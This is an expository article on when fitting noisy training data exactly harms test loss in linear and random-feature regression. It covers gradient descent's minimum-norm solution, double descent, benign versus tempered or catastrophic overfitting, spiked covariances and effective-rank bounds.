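# When fitting the training data exactly harms test loss: overfitting in linear and random-feature regression

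## The regression problem, gradient descent and three sources of error

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price or a patient's blood pressure, as a weighted sum of known quantities called features. Training sets the weights so that the predictions come close to the correct answers, called labels, on a collection of examples. A model with more weights than examples can usually match every label exactly. But labels contain noise from measurement errors and from influences that no feature captures, and a model that matches the labels exactly also fits this noise. This is called overfitting, and statistics courses have long treated it as a reason to distrust a perfect fit. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a textbook's statement that interpolating fits, which pass through every training point, are "unlikely to predict future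 data well at all".

Experiments with neural networks cast doubt on the rule. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image classifiers can fit entirely random labels, and that networks which fit partly wrong labels perfectly still classify new images reasonably well. According to Bartlett and colleagues, theorists began to formulate this puzzle at a Simons Institute programme in spring 2017. Belkin, Ma and Mandal then found that kernel methods, an older and much simpler family of models, can also fit the training data exactly and still predict accurately. Belkin's group and Spigler's group later measured test error as they added parameters. It rose to a peak at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit the training data exactly, and then fell again. Belkin's group named this shape double descent.

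Linear regression became the test case because its solution has a formula. But according to *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021), nobody had a good explanation of the curve, even for linear models, until a cluster of papers in early 2019. Those papers did not show that interpolation is safe, since the interpolating model predicts almost as well as any model could in some problems but worse than a model that ignores the data in others.

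### The set-up

Each input x is a list of d numbers. A fixed function φ, the feature map, turns it into p features φ(x), and a model with weights θ predicts φ(x)ᵀθ, the sum of the features times their weights. The labels follow

y = φ(x)ᵀθ* + ε,

where θ* stands for the true weights and ε for noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the input. The training loss is the average of (φ(x)ᵀθ − y)² over the n training examples. The population loss is the expected value of the same quantity on a fresh example from the same source, and the test loss estimates it from a held-out sample.

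Because the noise in a fresh label is independent of the input, the population loss splits into σ², which no predictor can remove, and a remainder that depends on the weights. This remainder is the excess risk. To write it down, assume that the features have mean zero, let Σ be their covariance matrix, and let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be its eigenvalues, each of which is the variance of the features along one direction. If e = θ − θ* is the error in the weights and e_i its component along the i-th direction, then

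excess risk = eᵀΣe = λ_1e_1² + λ_2e_2² + …

So an error in the weights raises the test loss in proportion to how much the features vary in its direction. Even a large error in a direction where the features hardly vary adds very little to the loss.

The formula for y assumes that the features can express the target. When they cannot, the part they miss may act as additional noise. Dar and colleagues work this out for a model that uses only some of a set of independent Gaussian features. Each omitted feature adds its variance times the square of its true weight to the noise variance σ². The labels can therefore act as if they were noisy even when the target has no measurement error.

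Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training feature vectors, and let y and ε be the vectors of labels and noise terms, so that y = Xθ* + ε. In the overparameterised case, p exceeds n. If no training feature vector is a linear combination of the others, Xθ = y has infinitely many solutions, because adding any vector z with Xz = 0 to one solution gives another. These vectors z form a space of p − n dimensions. All the solutions have zero training error, but their population losses can differ greatly.

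The random-feature model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Its features are φ_j(x) = s(w_jᵀx), where the vectors w_j are random and s is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts only the output weights, so the model is a special case of linear regression, as Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) note in *To Grok Grokking*.

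Random-feature regression becomes kernel regression as the number of features goes to infinity. For two inputs x and x′, the average of s(w_jᵀx)s(w_jᵀx′) over the features converges to a fixed number K(x, x′), called the kernel, which measures their similarity. The fitted model depends on the features only through K, so fitting it means solving a system of n equations, however many features there are. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, treat regression with any kernel as linear regression. They use Mercer's theorem, which writes K(x, x′) as a sum of terms λ_i f_i(x) f_i(x′), where the functions f_i are uncorrelated and have unit mean square. Kernel regression is then linear regression on the features √λ_i f_i(x), of which there may be infinitely many, and the λ_i serve as the covariance eigenvalues.

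The link to full neural networks is less direct. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, explain that when a network is so large that training barely moves its weights, its output is nearly linear in the weight changes, and its derivatives with respect to the initial weights serve as features. They add that this covers only "lazy" training. A network that learns its features during training can behave differently.

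### What gradient descent can change

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. With step size η, into which one can fold constant factors, the update is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + ηXᵀ(y − Xθ_t).

The vector y − Xθ_t lists the current error on each training example. Multiplying it by Xᵀ adds up the training feature vectors, each weighted by its error. Every step therefore lies in the span of the n training feature vectors, an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional weight space.

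Let P be the orthogonal projection onto that span. No step has a component outside the span, so that part of the weights never changes, and (I − P)θ_t = (I − P)θ_0 at every time t. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes this as a mild form of regularisation, because gradient descent at least does not enlarge that component.

Inside the span, training does converge. The vector of training errors r_t = y − Xθ_t obeys r_(t+1) = (I − ηXXᵀ)r_t. If η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the condition that Hastie and colleagues use, each step multiplies every component of r_t by a factor of at least zero and below one. The training errors then shrink geometrically to zero. Only one vector in the span interpolates, because the difference between two of them would lie in the span and also satisfy Xz = 0, which only the zero vector does. That vector is X⁺y, where X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹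 is the pseudoinverse of X. Putting the two parts together gives the end point for any start:

θ_∞ = (I − P)θ_0 + X⁺y.

From θ_0 = 0, gradient descent therefore reaches X⁺y, the minimum-norm interpolator. Any other interpolator is X⁺y + z with Xz = 0. Since z is perpendicular to the span, by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of this interpolator is ‖X⁺y‖² + ‖z‖², which is larger than ‖X⁺y‖². *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contains the same argument for continuous-time training, and *Fit without fear* (2021) extends it to kernels and to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖² to the training loss. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ridge solution tends to X⁺y, which is why this limit is called "ridgeless" regression.

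Gradient descent picks the shortest interpolating vector whatever Σ and θ* are, but the excess risk depends on both. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* already warned that the smallest norm does not predict how well a model generalises, using handwritten-digit recognition as its example.

### The error identity

Substitute y = Xθ* + ε into the end point. Because X⁺X = P, the result is θ_∞ = (I − P)θ_0 + Pθ* + X⁺ε, and subtracting θ* leaves

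θ_∞ − θ* = (I − P)(θ_0 − θ*) + X⁺ε.

The right-hand side contains every way that training to zero error can go wrong. The part of θ* outside the span is unseen signal, which the training examples do not determine. The part of θ_0 outside the span is leftover starting weight, which training never removes. The term X⁺ε is fitted noise, the model that gradient descent from zero would produce if the labels were only noise.

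Suppose, for example, that the true weights are (2, 0) and that the only training example has features (1, 1). Its clean label is 2, and noise of +1 makes it 3. Gradient descent from zero ends at (1.5, 1.5), which predicts 3. The error in the weights is (−0.5, 1.5), of which (−1, 1) comes from the part of the true weights that gradient descent misses and (0.5, 0.5) comes from the noise, split between the two features. If the features are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, the excess risk is 2.5. If the second feature has variance 0.25 instead, the same weights have an excess risk of 0.81.

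If training starts from (0, 2) instead, it ends at (0.5, 2.5), which also predicts 3 and has zero training error. The excess risk is 8.5 with equal variances and 3.81 with the weaker second feature. A model that always predicts zero would have an excess risk of 4 in both cases.

In a single data set the pieces can cancel in part, as they do here when the second feature is weaker. Averaging over the noise removes the cross term. With a = (I − P)(θ_0 − θ*),

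expected excess risk = aᵀΣa + σ² · trace(Σ(XᵀX)⁺).

When gradient descent starts at zero, these are the bias and variance that Hastie and colleagues give for the minimum-norm interpolator. If the starting weights are random, each with mean zero and variance ν², averaging over them also splits the first term in two. With u = (I − P)θ*, the unseen signal contributes uᵀΣu and the starting weights contribute ν² · trace((I − P)Σ). All three contributions are then positive and add up. A deliberately chosen start could instead cancel the unseen signal by agreeing with θ* outside the span.

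The trace in the noise term combines (XᵀX)⁺, which is large along directions in which the training examples varied only slightly, with Σ, which is large along directions in which fresh examples vary a lot. Fitted noise therefore increases test loss most in directions that vary little in the sample but substantially in the population. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved the training dynamics along each eigenvector of the sample covariance. In a direction with sample eigenvalue s above zero, the error that remains after long training is the noise divided by √s, so small eigenvalues amplify the noise. In directions with eigenvalue zero, which they call the frozen subspace, the whole gap between the starting weights and the true weights remains.

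The identity is purely algebraic, so it holds for any data distribution, provided that the training examples are linearly independent and training uses the squared loss and runs to convergence. It also holds when there are fewer features than examples. If the n examples span the whole weight space, then P = I, the unseen signal and the starting weights drop out, and only the fitted noise remains. The identity does not determine the size of each term, which depends on how the random matrix X relates to Σ.

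### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Sizes are easiest to compare as the amount of data grows. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning procedures in this way. A learning procedure is a rule that returns a model for a training set of any size, and it may use more features when n is larger. Let R_n be its population loss, averaged over random training sets of size n, and let R* be the lowest loss that any function can reach, which is σ² in the set-up above. The labels contain noise. Overfitting is then

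- benign if R_n tends to R*,
- tempered if R_n tends to a finite value above R*,
- catastrophic if R_n tends to infinity.

In terms of excess risk, the limits are zero, a positive constant and infinity. Tempered and catastrophic overfitting are both harmful.

In one-dimensional curve fitting, a polynomial that passes through all n noisy points swings more and more wildly between them as n grows, which is catastrophic overfitting. Joining the points with straight lines gives tempered overfitting. Some smoothing rules overfit benignly because they follow the true curve nearly everywhere, with only a very narrow spike at each data point. Copying the label of the nearest training example is tempered. With plenty of data, the neighbour has almost the same true value as the test point, but its label includes noise, so the excess risk tends to σ². Minimum-norm linear regression can overfit in any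 of these three ways, depending on the covariance spectrum through two counts of the low-variance directions, called effective ranks.

The classification describes a sequence of models, so no single trained model is benign or catastrophic in this sense. It also depends on what else changes as n grows. Mallinar and colleagues mostly keep the task fixed and add examples, as a practitioner with a growing data set would, while Hastie and colleagues let p and n grow in proportion. Some disagreements over whether interpolation is harmless come from this choice rather than from the mathematics.

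A tempered limit also does not prove that fitting the noise raised the test loss. Mallinar and colleagues point out that a model too small to express the target ends at a finite loss above R* too, even though it does not overfit.

### Yardsticks for harm

Zhou and colleagues object to comparing with R* because it mixes the effect of fitting the noise with the difficulty of the problem. They instead train a ridge model on the same data, choose the penalty that gives the lowest population loss, and divide the interpolator's loss by that model's loss. They call the ratio the cost of overfitting. A ratio near one means that no choice of penalty would have helped much, even if both models are poor. The best-stopped model, meaning gradient descent stopped at its best point, is a similar baseline, since stopping early has an effect close to that of a ridge penalty.

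A third, much weaker standard is the predictor that always outputs zero. Its excess risk, called the null risk, is the excess risk at θ = 0. A trained model with excess risk above the null risk does worse than this predictor, which uses no data.

The same model can pass one of these standards and fail another. The table below assumes 100 training examples, noise variance 1, independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and gradient descent started at zero. The weak-signal case has 10,000 features and a θ* of squared length 1, and the strong-signal case has 110 features and a θ* of squared length 20. The interpolator's losses come from exact expressions that Dar and colleagues derive, and the ridge losses come from the corresponding large-sample formula.

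| Model | Population loss, weak signal, p = 10,000 | Population loss, strong signal, p = 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 1.995 | about 5.9 |
| Always zero | 2 | 21 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 2.0001 | 13.9 |

With 10,000 features, the interpolator has twice the lowest possible loss, yet the best ridge model is only about 0.3 per cent better, so fitting the noise adds little to the loss. Most of the excess loss comes from signal the model hasn't seen. The 100 training examples span only one hundredth of the dimensions of the weight space, and no penalty on the weights can recover the signal outside that span. The interpolator does no better than predicting zero, which someone who compared it only with the ridge model would miss.

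With 110 features, the interpolator has a loss a third lower than the zero predictor's, so it has learned some of the signal, but its loss is still more than twice that of the best ridge model. Fitted noise accounts for about 11.1 of its 12.9 excess risk, because 110 features are barely enough to fit 100 labels and some directions have tiny sample eigenvalues. A penalty or early stopping would have prevented most of the damage.

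Comparison with ridge regression can also show no harm from overfitting. When θ* points along the highest-variance directions, the best penalty is sometimes zero, and Hastie and colleagues give a model of this kind in which the interpolator is the best member of the ridge family at large p/n. Its cost of overfitting is then exactly one, whatever its excess risk.

On real data the choice is partly practical. We usually don't know σ² or θ*, so we don't know the lowest possible loss, but we can estimate the loss of the interpolator, the zero predictor and ridge models with a range of penalties on a held-out sample. We can't know the best penalty exactly, but Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing it by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each example after fitting it to all the others, does as well in the large-sample limit.

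## Exact formulas: equal feature variances and one strong direction

For a few idealised kinds of features, there are exact formulas for the averages of the unseen signal and the fitted noise over the random matrix X. In the simplest kind, the features are independent and all have variance 1. Σ is then the identity matrix, so the features vary equally in every direction and the excess risk is the squared length of the error in the weights.

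### Equal variances

Write γ = p/n for the number of features per training example. Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow to infinity while γ and |θ*|², the squared length of the true weights, stay fixed. They prove that the excess risk of gradient descent started at zero converges to

- σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1,
- |θ*|²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

The features need not be Gaussian. It is enough that they are independent and identically distributed, with slightly more than four finite moments.

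The signal term, |θ*|²(1 − 1/γ), is the average squared length of the part of θ* that gradient descent misses because it lies outside the span of the training examples. With equal variances, this span is randomly oriented, so on average it captures a fraction n/p of the squared length of θ*. Below the threshold the examples span the whole space, so there is no signal term.

The noise term is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) calculate it for Gaussian features at any finite n and p in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. The i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is one over the squared distance from the i-th training feature vector to the span of the others. Since the others span n − 1 dimensions, the squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussian numbers, and its reciprocal averages 1/(p − n − 1). Summing the n entries gives σ²n/(p − n − 1),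 which tends to σ²/(γ − 1). Below the threshold, examples and features swap roles, which gives σ²p/(n − p − 1). Hastie and colleagues point out that the limit below the threshold is the same for any well-behaved covariance, not just equal variances. If a feature varies twice as much, least squares estimates its weight twice as precisely, and the two effects cancel in the loss.

With σ² = 1 and |θ*|² = 5, a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5.

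| γ = p/n | Unseen signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 0.01 | 4.96 |

Just above the threshold, the interpolator has twice the error of the zero predictor. The two errors are equal at γ = 1.25. The interpolator's error is lowest near γ = 1.8, then rises slowly. If |θ*|² is no larger than σ², the interpolator does not beat the zero predictor at any γ above 1.

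At γ = 10 the noise adds only 0.11 to the excess risk, but the model has lost nine tenths of the signal. Hastie and colleagues also give the limiting squared length of the fitted weights, |θ*|²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), which is 0.61 here, against 5 for the true weights, so the interpolator is close to the zero predictor. It still passes through every noisy label, but with small weights on many features, whose contributions nearly cancel out on a fresh example. In the earlier classification, equal variances give tempered overfitting at every fixed γ above 1 and never benign overfitting, because the noise term only becomes small when the signal term is close to its maximum.

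Each row of the table describes a different problem, with the same total signal spread over more features. Adding features to a fixed problem is different because the new features can carry signal the model previously missed. Belkin and colleagues study this with D independent Gaussian features, of which the model uses p and the rest act as noise. They plot a case with D = 100, n = 40, σ² = 0.04 and |θ*|² = 1. If the p features are selected at random, their formula gives the lowest population loss, about 0.67, when the model uses all 100. If the true squared weights fall off as 1/j² and the model takes the features in order of importance, the lowest loss is about 0.12, with 14 features. The exact formulas therefore favour heavy overparameterisation in this case only when the useful features can't be identified in advance.

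### Why the loss peaks at p = n

The noise term is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the singular values s of X, which measure how far the training examples extend in each direction of their span. One tiny singular value is therefore enough to make the loss very large.

The Marchenko–Pastur law implies that, for equal variances, the squared singular values divided by n fill the interval from (√γ − 1)² to (√γ + 1)² when n and p are large and γ is above 1. The lower end is 4.7 at γ = 10, 0.17 at γ = 2 and 0.0024 at γ = 1.1, and it reaches zero at γ = 1. With 100 examples, a single value at 0.0024 would add 4.2σ² to the excess risk.

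A small example shows how fitting noise can increase test loss. Suppose that all the true weights are zero and that two training examples have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The first label is correct, at 0, and the second contains noise of +1. To fit the first example, the first weight must be 0. The second example then has to be fit using the second feature alone, and since that feature's value is only 0.1, its weight must be 10. With unit variances, the excess risk is 100. If we add a third feature with the value 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, the minimum-norm solution puts nearly all the weight on the new feature. It still fits the noise exactly, but with much smaller weights, so the excess risk falls to 0.99.

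At p = n the average is infinite, because the squared distance in Belkin and colleagues' calculation is the square of a single Gaussian variable, which is so often close to zero that its reciprocal has no finite mean. Their formula gives an infinite expected loss for p = n − 1, n and n + 1 and a finite one for every other p, although any single trained model has a finite loss.

Choosing a different interpolator does not remove the peak. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, note that every linear model that fits the training labels exactly must fit the noise within the span of the examples. With equal variances, nothing the model adds outside the span can offset the resulting error. The peak also occurs with unequal variances. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026) proves that the variance diverges at the threshold for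 any covariance whose largest eigenvalue stays bounded.

The peak does not require measurement noise, since signal that the features cannot express has the same effect. Belkin and colleagues prove this for a Fourier series, in which the features are a random subset of the frequencies and the labels are noise-free values of the function at random points. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) gives the resulting risk curve for a sample of a quarter of the points. The loss rises sharply as the share of frequencies in the model approaches one quarter, and then falls again. If the model includes every relevant feature and the labels have no noise, the equal-variance formula has only the signal term and no peak.

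### When more data raise the loss

Since γ is p/n, adding examples can move a model to the peak just as removing features can. Take p = 100 with the same noise and signal as before. With 50 examples, γ is 2 and the excess risk is 3.5. With 90 examples, the excess risk rises to 9.5, of which 9 comes from fitting noise. With 200 examples, γ is 0.5, well below the threshold, and the excess risk falls to 1.

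Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains why adding training examples can increase test loss. He ran ridgeless regression with 1,000 Gaussian features, |θ*| = 1 and σ = 0.1, and averaged the test loss over 50 trials at each sample size. As he added examples, the loss fell, rose to a peak at n = 1,000, then fell again, in close agreement with the formula.

Each new example has two effects. It enlarges the span, which can only reduce the unseen signal. It also brings a new noisy label to fit, and Nakkiran gives the exact cost. If X is the old data matrix and x the new feature vector, the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ rises by

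(1 + |(Xᵀ)⁺x|²) / (squared length of the part of x outside the old span).

The numerator is at least 1, so the noise term grows with n while n is below p. The denominator averages p − n. When n is much smaller than p, most of a new feature vector x lies outside the span, and the model can fit the new label with a small change in the weights. When n is nearly p, almost all of x lies inside the span, where the earlier labels have already fixed the weights. The model must then fit the new label's noise using the small part of x outside the span, which takes a large change in the weights, as in the example with the feature value of 0.1.

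Setting the derivative of the limiting formula to zero shows that the excess risk stops falling and starts rising at n = p(1 − σ/|θ*|). With p = 100 and the numbers above, this turning point is at about 55 examples. The excess risk there is about 3.5, and it does not return to that level until there are about 130 examples. Someone with 90 examples could cut the excess risk by more than 60 per cent by discarding 35 of them at random. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, every example up to the threshold makes the model worse. In Nakkiran's experiment the signal is strong, so the turning point is at 900 examples and the threshold is at 1,000.

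These results are averages over training sets, so they don't show whether the increase is large compared with the variation between training sets. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) addresses this with central limit theorems for the risk. Under certain assumptions, the confidence intervals for different sample sizes confirm that a larger sample can give a higher risk.

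Adding data increases test loss here because the training procedure is poor. A ridge penalty tuned to each sample size removes the peak.

### One strong direction

Real data usually vary much more in some directions than in others, but equal variances rule this out. The simplest way to include this is a covariance Σ with one strong direction. Each feature vector is then the sum of a "spike" along a fixed direction u and a "bulk" that varies equally in all p directions. If the bulk has variance 1 in each direction and the spike has variance s, Σ has one eigenvalue of 1 + s and p − 1 eigenvalues of 1.

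Such a covariance arises easily. Mahdaviyeh and Naulet (2019), in *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator*, borrow an example in which every feature has variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation. The strong direction is the average of all the features, and its strength grows in proportion to p. With 10,000 features, s is about 10,000 times the bulk variance if the correlation is 0.5, and about 100 times if it is 0.01.

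Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derive the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator in this model. As before, n and p go to infinity with γ = p/n fixed. Let a be the component of θ* along u. With bulk variance 1 and γ above 1, the excess risk converges to

σ²/(γ − 1) + (1 − 1/γ) · [ |θ*|² + a² · s(γ² − 2γ − s)/(γ + s)² ].

The noise term is the same as for equal variances, because one strong direction among very many has little effect on the fitted noise. The signal term changes, and it depends on the part of the target along u. The strong direction makes no difference below the threshold.

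Li and Sonthalia then let γ go to infinity and sort the outcomes by how fast s grows with γ. In the earlier classification the sample grew, whereas here it is already infinite and the number of features per example grows. The result below is for a target that is a linear function of the features.

| Strength s as γ → ∞ | θ* has a part along u | θ* perpendicular to u |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Tempered, limit \|θ*\|² + sa² | Tempered, limit \|θ*\|² |
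| Grows, but more slowly than γ² | Catastrophic | Tempered, limit \|θ*\|² |
| Equals φγ² for a constant φ | Tempered, limit \|θ*\|² + (1/φ − 1)a² | Tempered, limit \|θ*\|² |
| Grows faster than γ² | Benign if θ* lies wholly along u, otherwise tempered | Tempered, limit \|θ*\|² |

In the column for targets with a part along u, strengthening u first sends the excess risk to infinity and brings it to zero only at much greater strength. This is surprising because strengthening a direction that carries the signal ought to make the problem easier.

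When θ* has length 1 and lies along u, the signal term simplifies to γ(γ − 1)(1 + s)/(γ + s)². It is largest at s = γ − 2, where it equals γ/4. For γ = 100 and σ² = 1, fitted noise adds 0.01 at each of the four strengths below.

| Strength s | Share of the true weight recovered | Excess risk from signal | Excess risk of zero predictor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 25.0 | 101 | 0.25 |
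| 10,000 | 99% | 0.97 | 10,001 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.0099 | 1,000,001 | about 1 in 100 million |

The share of the true weight that the model recovers explains the pattern. Montanari (2025) presents a more general formula for this share in a lecture (*Overparametrized models*), based on a theorem that he and Chen Cheng proved in 2022. Ridgeless regression behaves as if it had a ridge penalty, which the low-variance directions create. The effective penalty λ⋆ is the value that makes the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + λ⋆) over all directions equal n. On average, the model keeps a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + λ⋆) of the true weight in direction i. With one strong direction and a bulk of variance 1, λ⋆ is about γ − 1, or 99 in the table, and the formula reproduces Li and Sonthalia's result for an aligned target.

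At s = 100 the model recovers about half of the weight on the strong direction, because the minimum-norm solution fits each label partly with thousands of weak directions that are useless on new data. The squared error in the weight is multiplied by the strong direction's variance of 101, which gives a large loss. At s = 1,000,000 the model misses only one ten-thousandth of the weight, and the square of that is small enough to outweigh the much larger variance. The loss rises until s = 98 because the variance grows faster than the squared error shrinks, then falls because the squared error shrinks faster.

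Fitting noise therefore has little to do with the infinite limit. Noise contributes 0.01 to the excess risk of 25, and the limit would be infinite even without it. At s = 100, a ridge penalty would increase the loss, because by Montanari's formula it raises λ⋆ and shrinks the strong weight further. This catastrophic case therefore counts as harmless when measured by the cost of overfitting, which compares the interpolator with the best ridge model.

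The excess risk can also be compared with that of the zero predictor, which is 1 + s because a stronger direction with the same true weight makes the target vary more. Leaving out the tiny noise term, the ratio of the first to the second is γ(γ − 1)/(γ + s)². This falls steadily as s grows, so a stronger direction always helps by this measure. Mahdaviyeh and Naulet use the same comparison and prove that, under some limits on the noise and the strength, the ratio goes to zero when p/n goes to infinity and the strong variances grow faster than p/n. Li and Sonthalia's catastrophic regime is part of this range. For instance, when s grows like γ^1.5, the excess risk goes to infinity while its ratio to the zero predictor's goes to zero.

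Whether a case in this table counts as "catastrophic" therefore depends heavily on the scaling. If one rescales the labels so that the target always has variance 1, as is common before training, the excess risk of an aligned target never goes to infinity. It stays tempered while s grows no faster than γ, and becomes benign once s grows faster. Interpolation is still harmful in the middle of the range. At s = 100 the interpolator leaves a quarter of the target's variance unexplained, whereas ordinary regression on the strong direction alone would have an excess risk of about 0.01 with 100 examples.

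The same caution applies to Li and Sonthalia's finding that aligning the target with the strong direction can raise the excess risk. By their formula, alignment lowers the excess risk only if s exceeds γ(γ − 2), which is 9,800 at γ = 100. With the same γ and s = 100, the excess risk is 25 for an aligned target and 0.99 for a perpendicular one. But the perpendicular target has a variance of only 1, so the model has learned about 1 per cent of it, compared with about 75 per cent of the aligned target.

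Their results for misspecified targets depend less on units. If the labels weight the spike and the bulk differently, no linear function of the features matches the target exactly, because the model receives only the sum of the two parts. Benign overfitting is then impossible at any spike strength. If the target's dependence on the spike also changes between training and test data, the loss goes to infinity whenever s grows with γ. A stronger spike no longer helps, because it makes the model learn the wrong relationship more accurately. Li and Sonthalia also trained three-layer ReLU networks on such data. Alignment raised the error when the labels depended on the spike with weight 0.1, lowered it at weight 1 and raised it again at weight 10, which broadly agrees with the linear theory.

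### Idealised features and infinite samples

Each of these formulas is exact only in a limit or for one distribution, and their error is largest near the peak, where overfitting does the most harm. For p = 100 and n = 90, the limiting formula gives 9.5, but the exact Gaussian formula of Belkin and colleagues gives 10.5. Hastie and colleagues prove error bounds for their approximation at finite n and p, but the bounds require p/n to stay a fixed distance away from 1.

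Excess risk also varies between training sets, and Zhu and Lu study this spread for independent features of variance 1. At fixed n and p, the chance that the excess risk exceeds a large value x falls only as a power of x, with exponent (|p − n| + 1)/2. The average is therefore infinite at p = n, where the exponent is 1/2, and finite at p = n + 2, where it is 3/2, which agrees with Belkin and colleagues' result. With 100 examples and 110 features the exponent is 5.5, so doubling an already large x makes exceeding it about 45 times less likely. The extreme values come from a single near-zero eigenvalue, whose effect any fixed ridge penalty caps. As n grows with p/n fixed, the chance of a given excess over the limiting risk shrinks roughly like e to the power −n log n without a penalty, but at least as fast as e to the power −n² (up to constants) with one. Both chances are negligible in large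 samples, so the difference matters most for small data sets near the threshold.

The assumptions about the features are harder to check. Hastie and colleagues assume the features are a fixed linear map of independent random numbers. Li and Sonthalia require the bulk to look the same after any rotation. Zhu and Lu exclude discrete features, such as counts or categories, because their estimates of the small eigenvalues can fail for such features. Montanari's version covers many more covariances, including those of infinitely many features, but it requires the feature vectors to be well concentrated. They are not if, for instance, some examples have much longer feature vectors than others. The formulas may or may not hold on data that violate these assumptions.

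Fixed features are a further restriction. In an example from Montanari, the target is a single neuron applied to d inputs. A one-neuron network learns this target from slightly more than d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. A very wide network that training barely changes behaves like linear regression, and its error stays large until n exceeds high powers of d.

Finally, the proportional limit assumes that each new example comes with γ new features, all of comparable variance apart from the strong direction. A kernel has infinitely many features at every sample size, and their variances decrease without a clear break between strong and weak. Since p/n is then infinite, the equal-variance formula would wrongly predict that the model learns nothing.

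## Finite-sample bounds for any covariance spectrum

When features differ widely in variance, the number of features is a poor guide to how much fitting noise harms test loss. A problem with one training example can be solved exactly and gives a better measure. The example's i-th feature is √λ_i or −√λ_i with equal probability, independently of the others, so its variance is λ_i. The true weights are all zero, so the label is pure noise with variance σ².

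The squared length of this feature vector is always λ_1 + λ_2 + …, and in the minimum-norm interpolator feature i supplies a fraction λ_i/(λ_1 + λ_2 + …) of the noisy label. On a fresh example the signs are different, so these contributions partly cancel. On average only their squares add up, which gives

expected excess risk = σ² · (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)/(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² = σ²/R_0.

With a single feature the excess risk is σ², because every prediction carries the full noise of the training label. With 100 features of equal variance it is 0.01σ². With infinitely many features of variance 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, it is 0.6σ², more than the 0.5σ² for two equal features, because the first feature has three quarters of the total variance and the fit puts three quarters of the noise on it. R_0, which is 1, 100 and 5/3 in the three cases, counts the features but gives weak ones little weight. It is the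 simplest example of an effective rank.

### The noise term

With many training examples, the model can estimate the weights on a few strong directions accurately, and only the remaining directions have to spread the noise. Bartlett and colleagues therefore set aside the k directions of highest variance and measure the rest with two effective ranks:

- r_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …)/λ_(k+1),
- R_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …)²/(λ_(k+1)² + λ_(k+2)² + …).

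If the remaining directions all have the same variance, r_k and R_k both equal the number of those directions. Otherwise R_k is larger than r_k, but never more than its square. For the variances 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, r_k is 4/3 and R_k is 5/3 for every k, because removing the largest variance leaves the same sequence scaled by 1/4.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues has two cases. If k* is below a certain fixed fraction of n, then fitting the noise raises the excess risk by an amount of order

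σ² (k*/n + n/R_(k*)).

This expression is both an upper bound that holds with high probability and a lower bound on the expected excess risk, up to constant factors. If k* is above that fraction, or if no k qualifies, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ², however large n is.

The two terms come from a split between directions that the model learns and directions that absorb noise. The fitted weights depend on the n × n matrix XXᵀ, which is a sum of one random matrix per direction. Let T be the total variance of the directions beyond k*. The matrices for these directions add up to a matrix whose average is T times the identity. Because r_(k*) is at least bn, no single direction dominates this matrix, and the proof shows that all n of its eigenvalues lie within a constant factor of T. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the identity to XXᵀ, so the many weak directions act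 on the few strong ones much like a ridge penalty, although the model still fits every label.

Each of the k* strong directions then adds about σ²/n to the excess risk, as in ordinary regression with many more examples than features. In a weak direction with variance λ_i, fitting the noise produces a weight with variance of about nλ_iσ²/T². Multiplying by λ_i and summing over the weak directions gives σ²n/R_(k*), which is n times the excess risk of the one-example problem because the model now fits n noisy labels instead of one.

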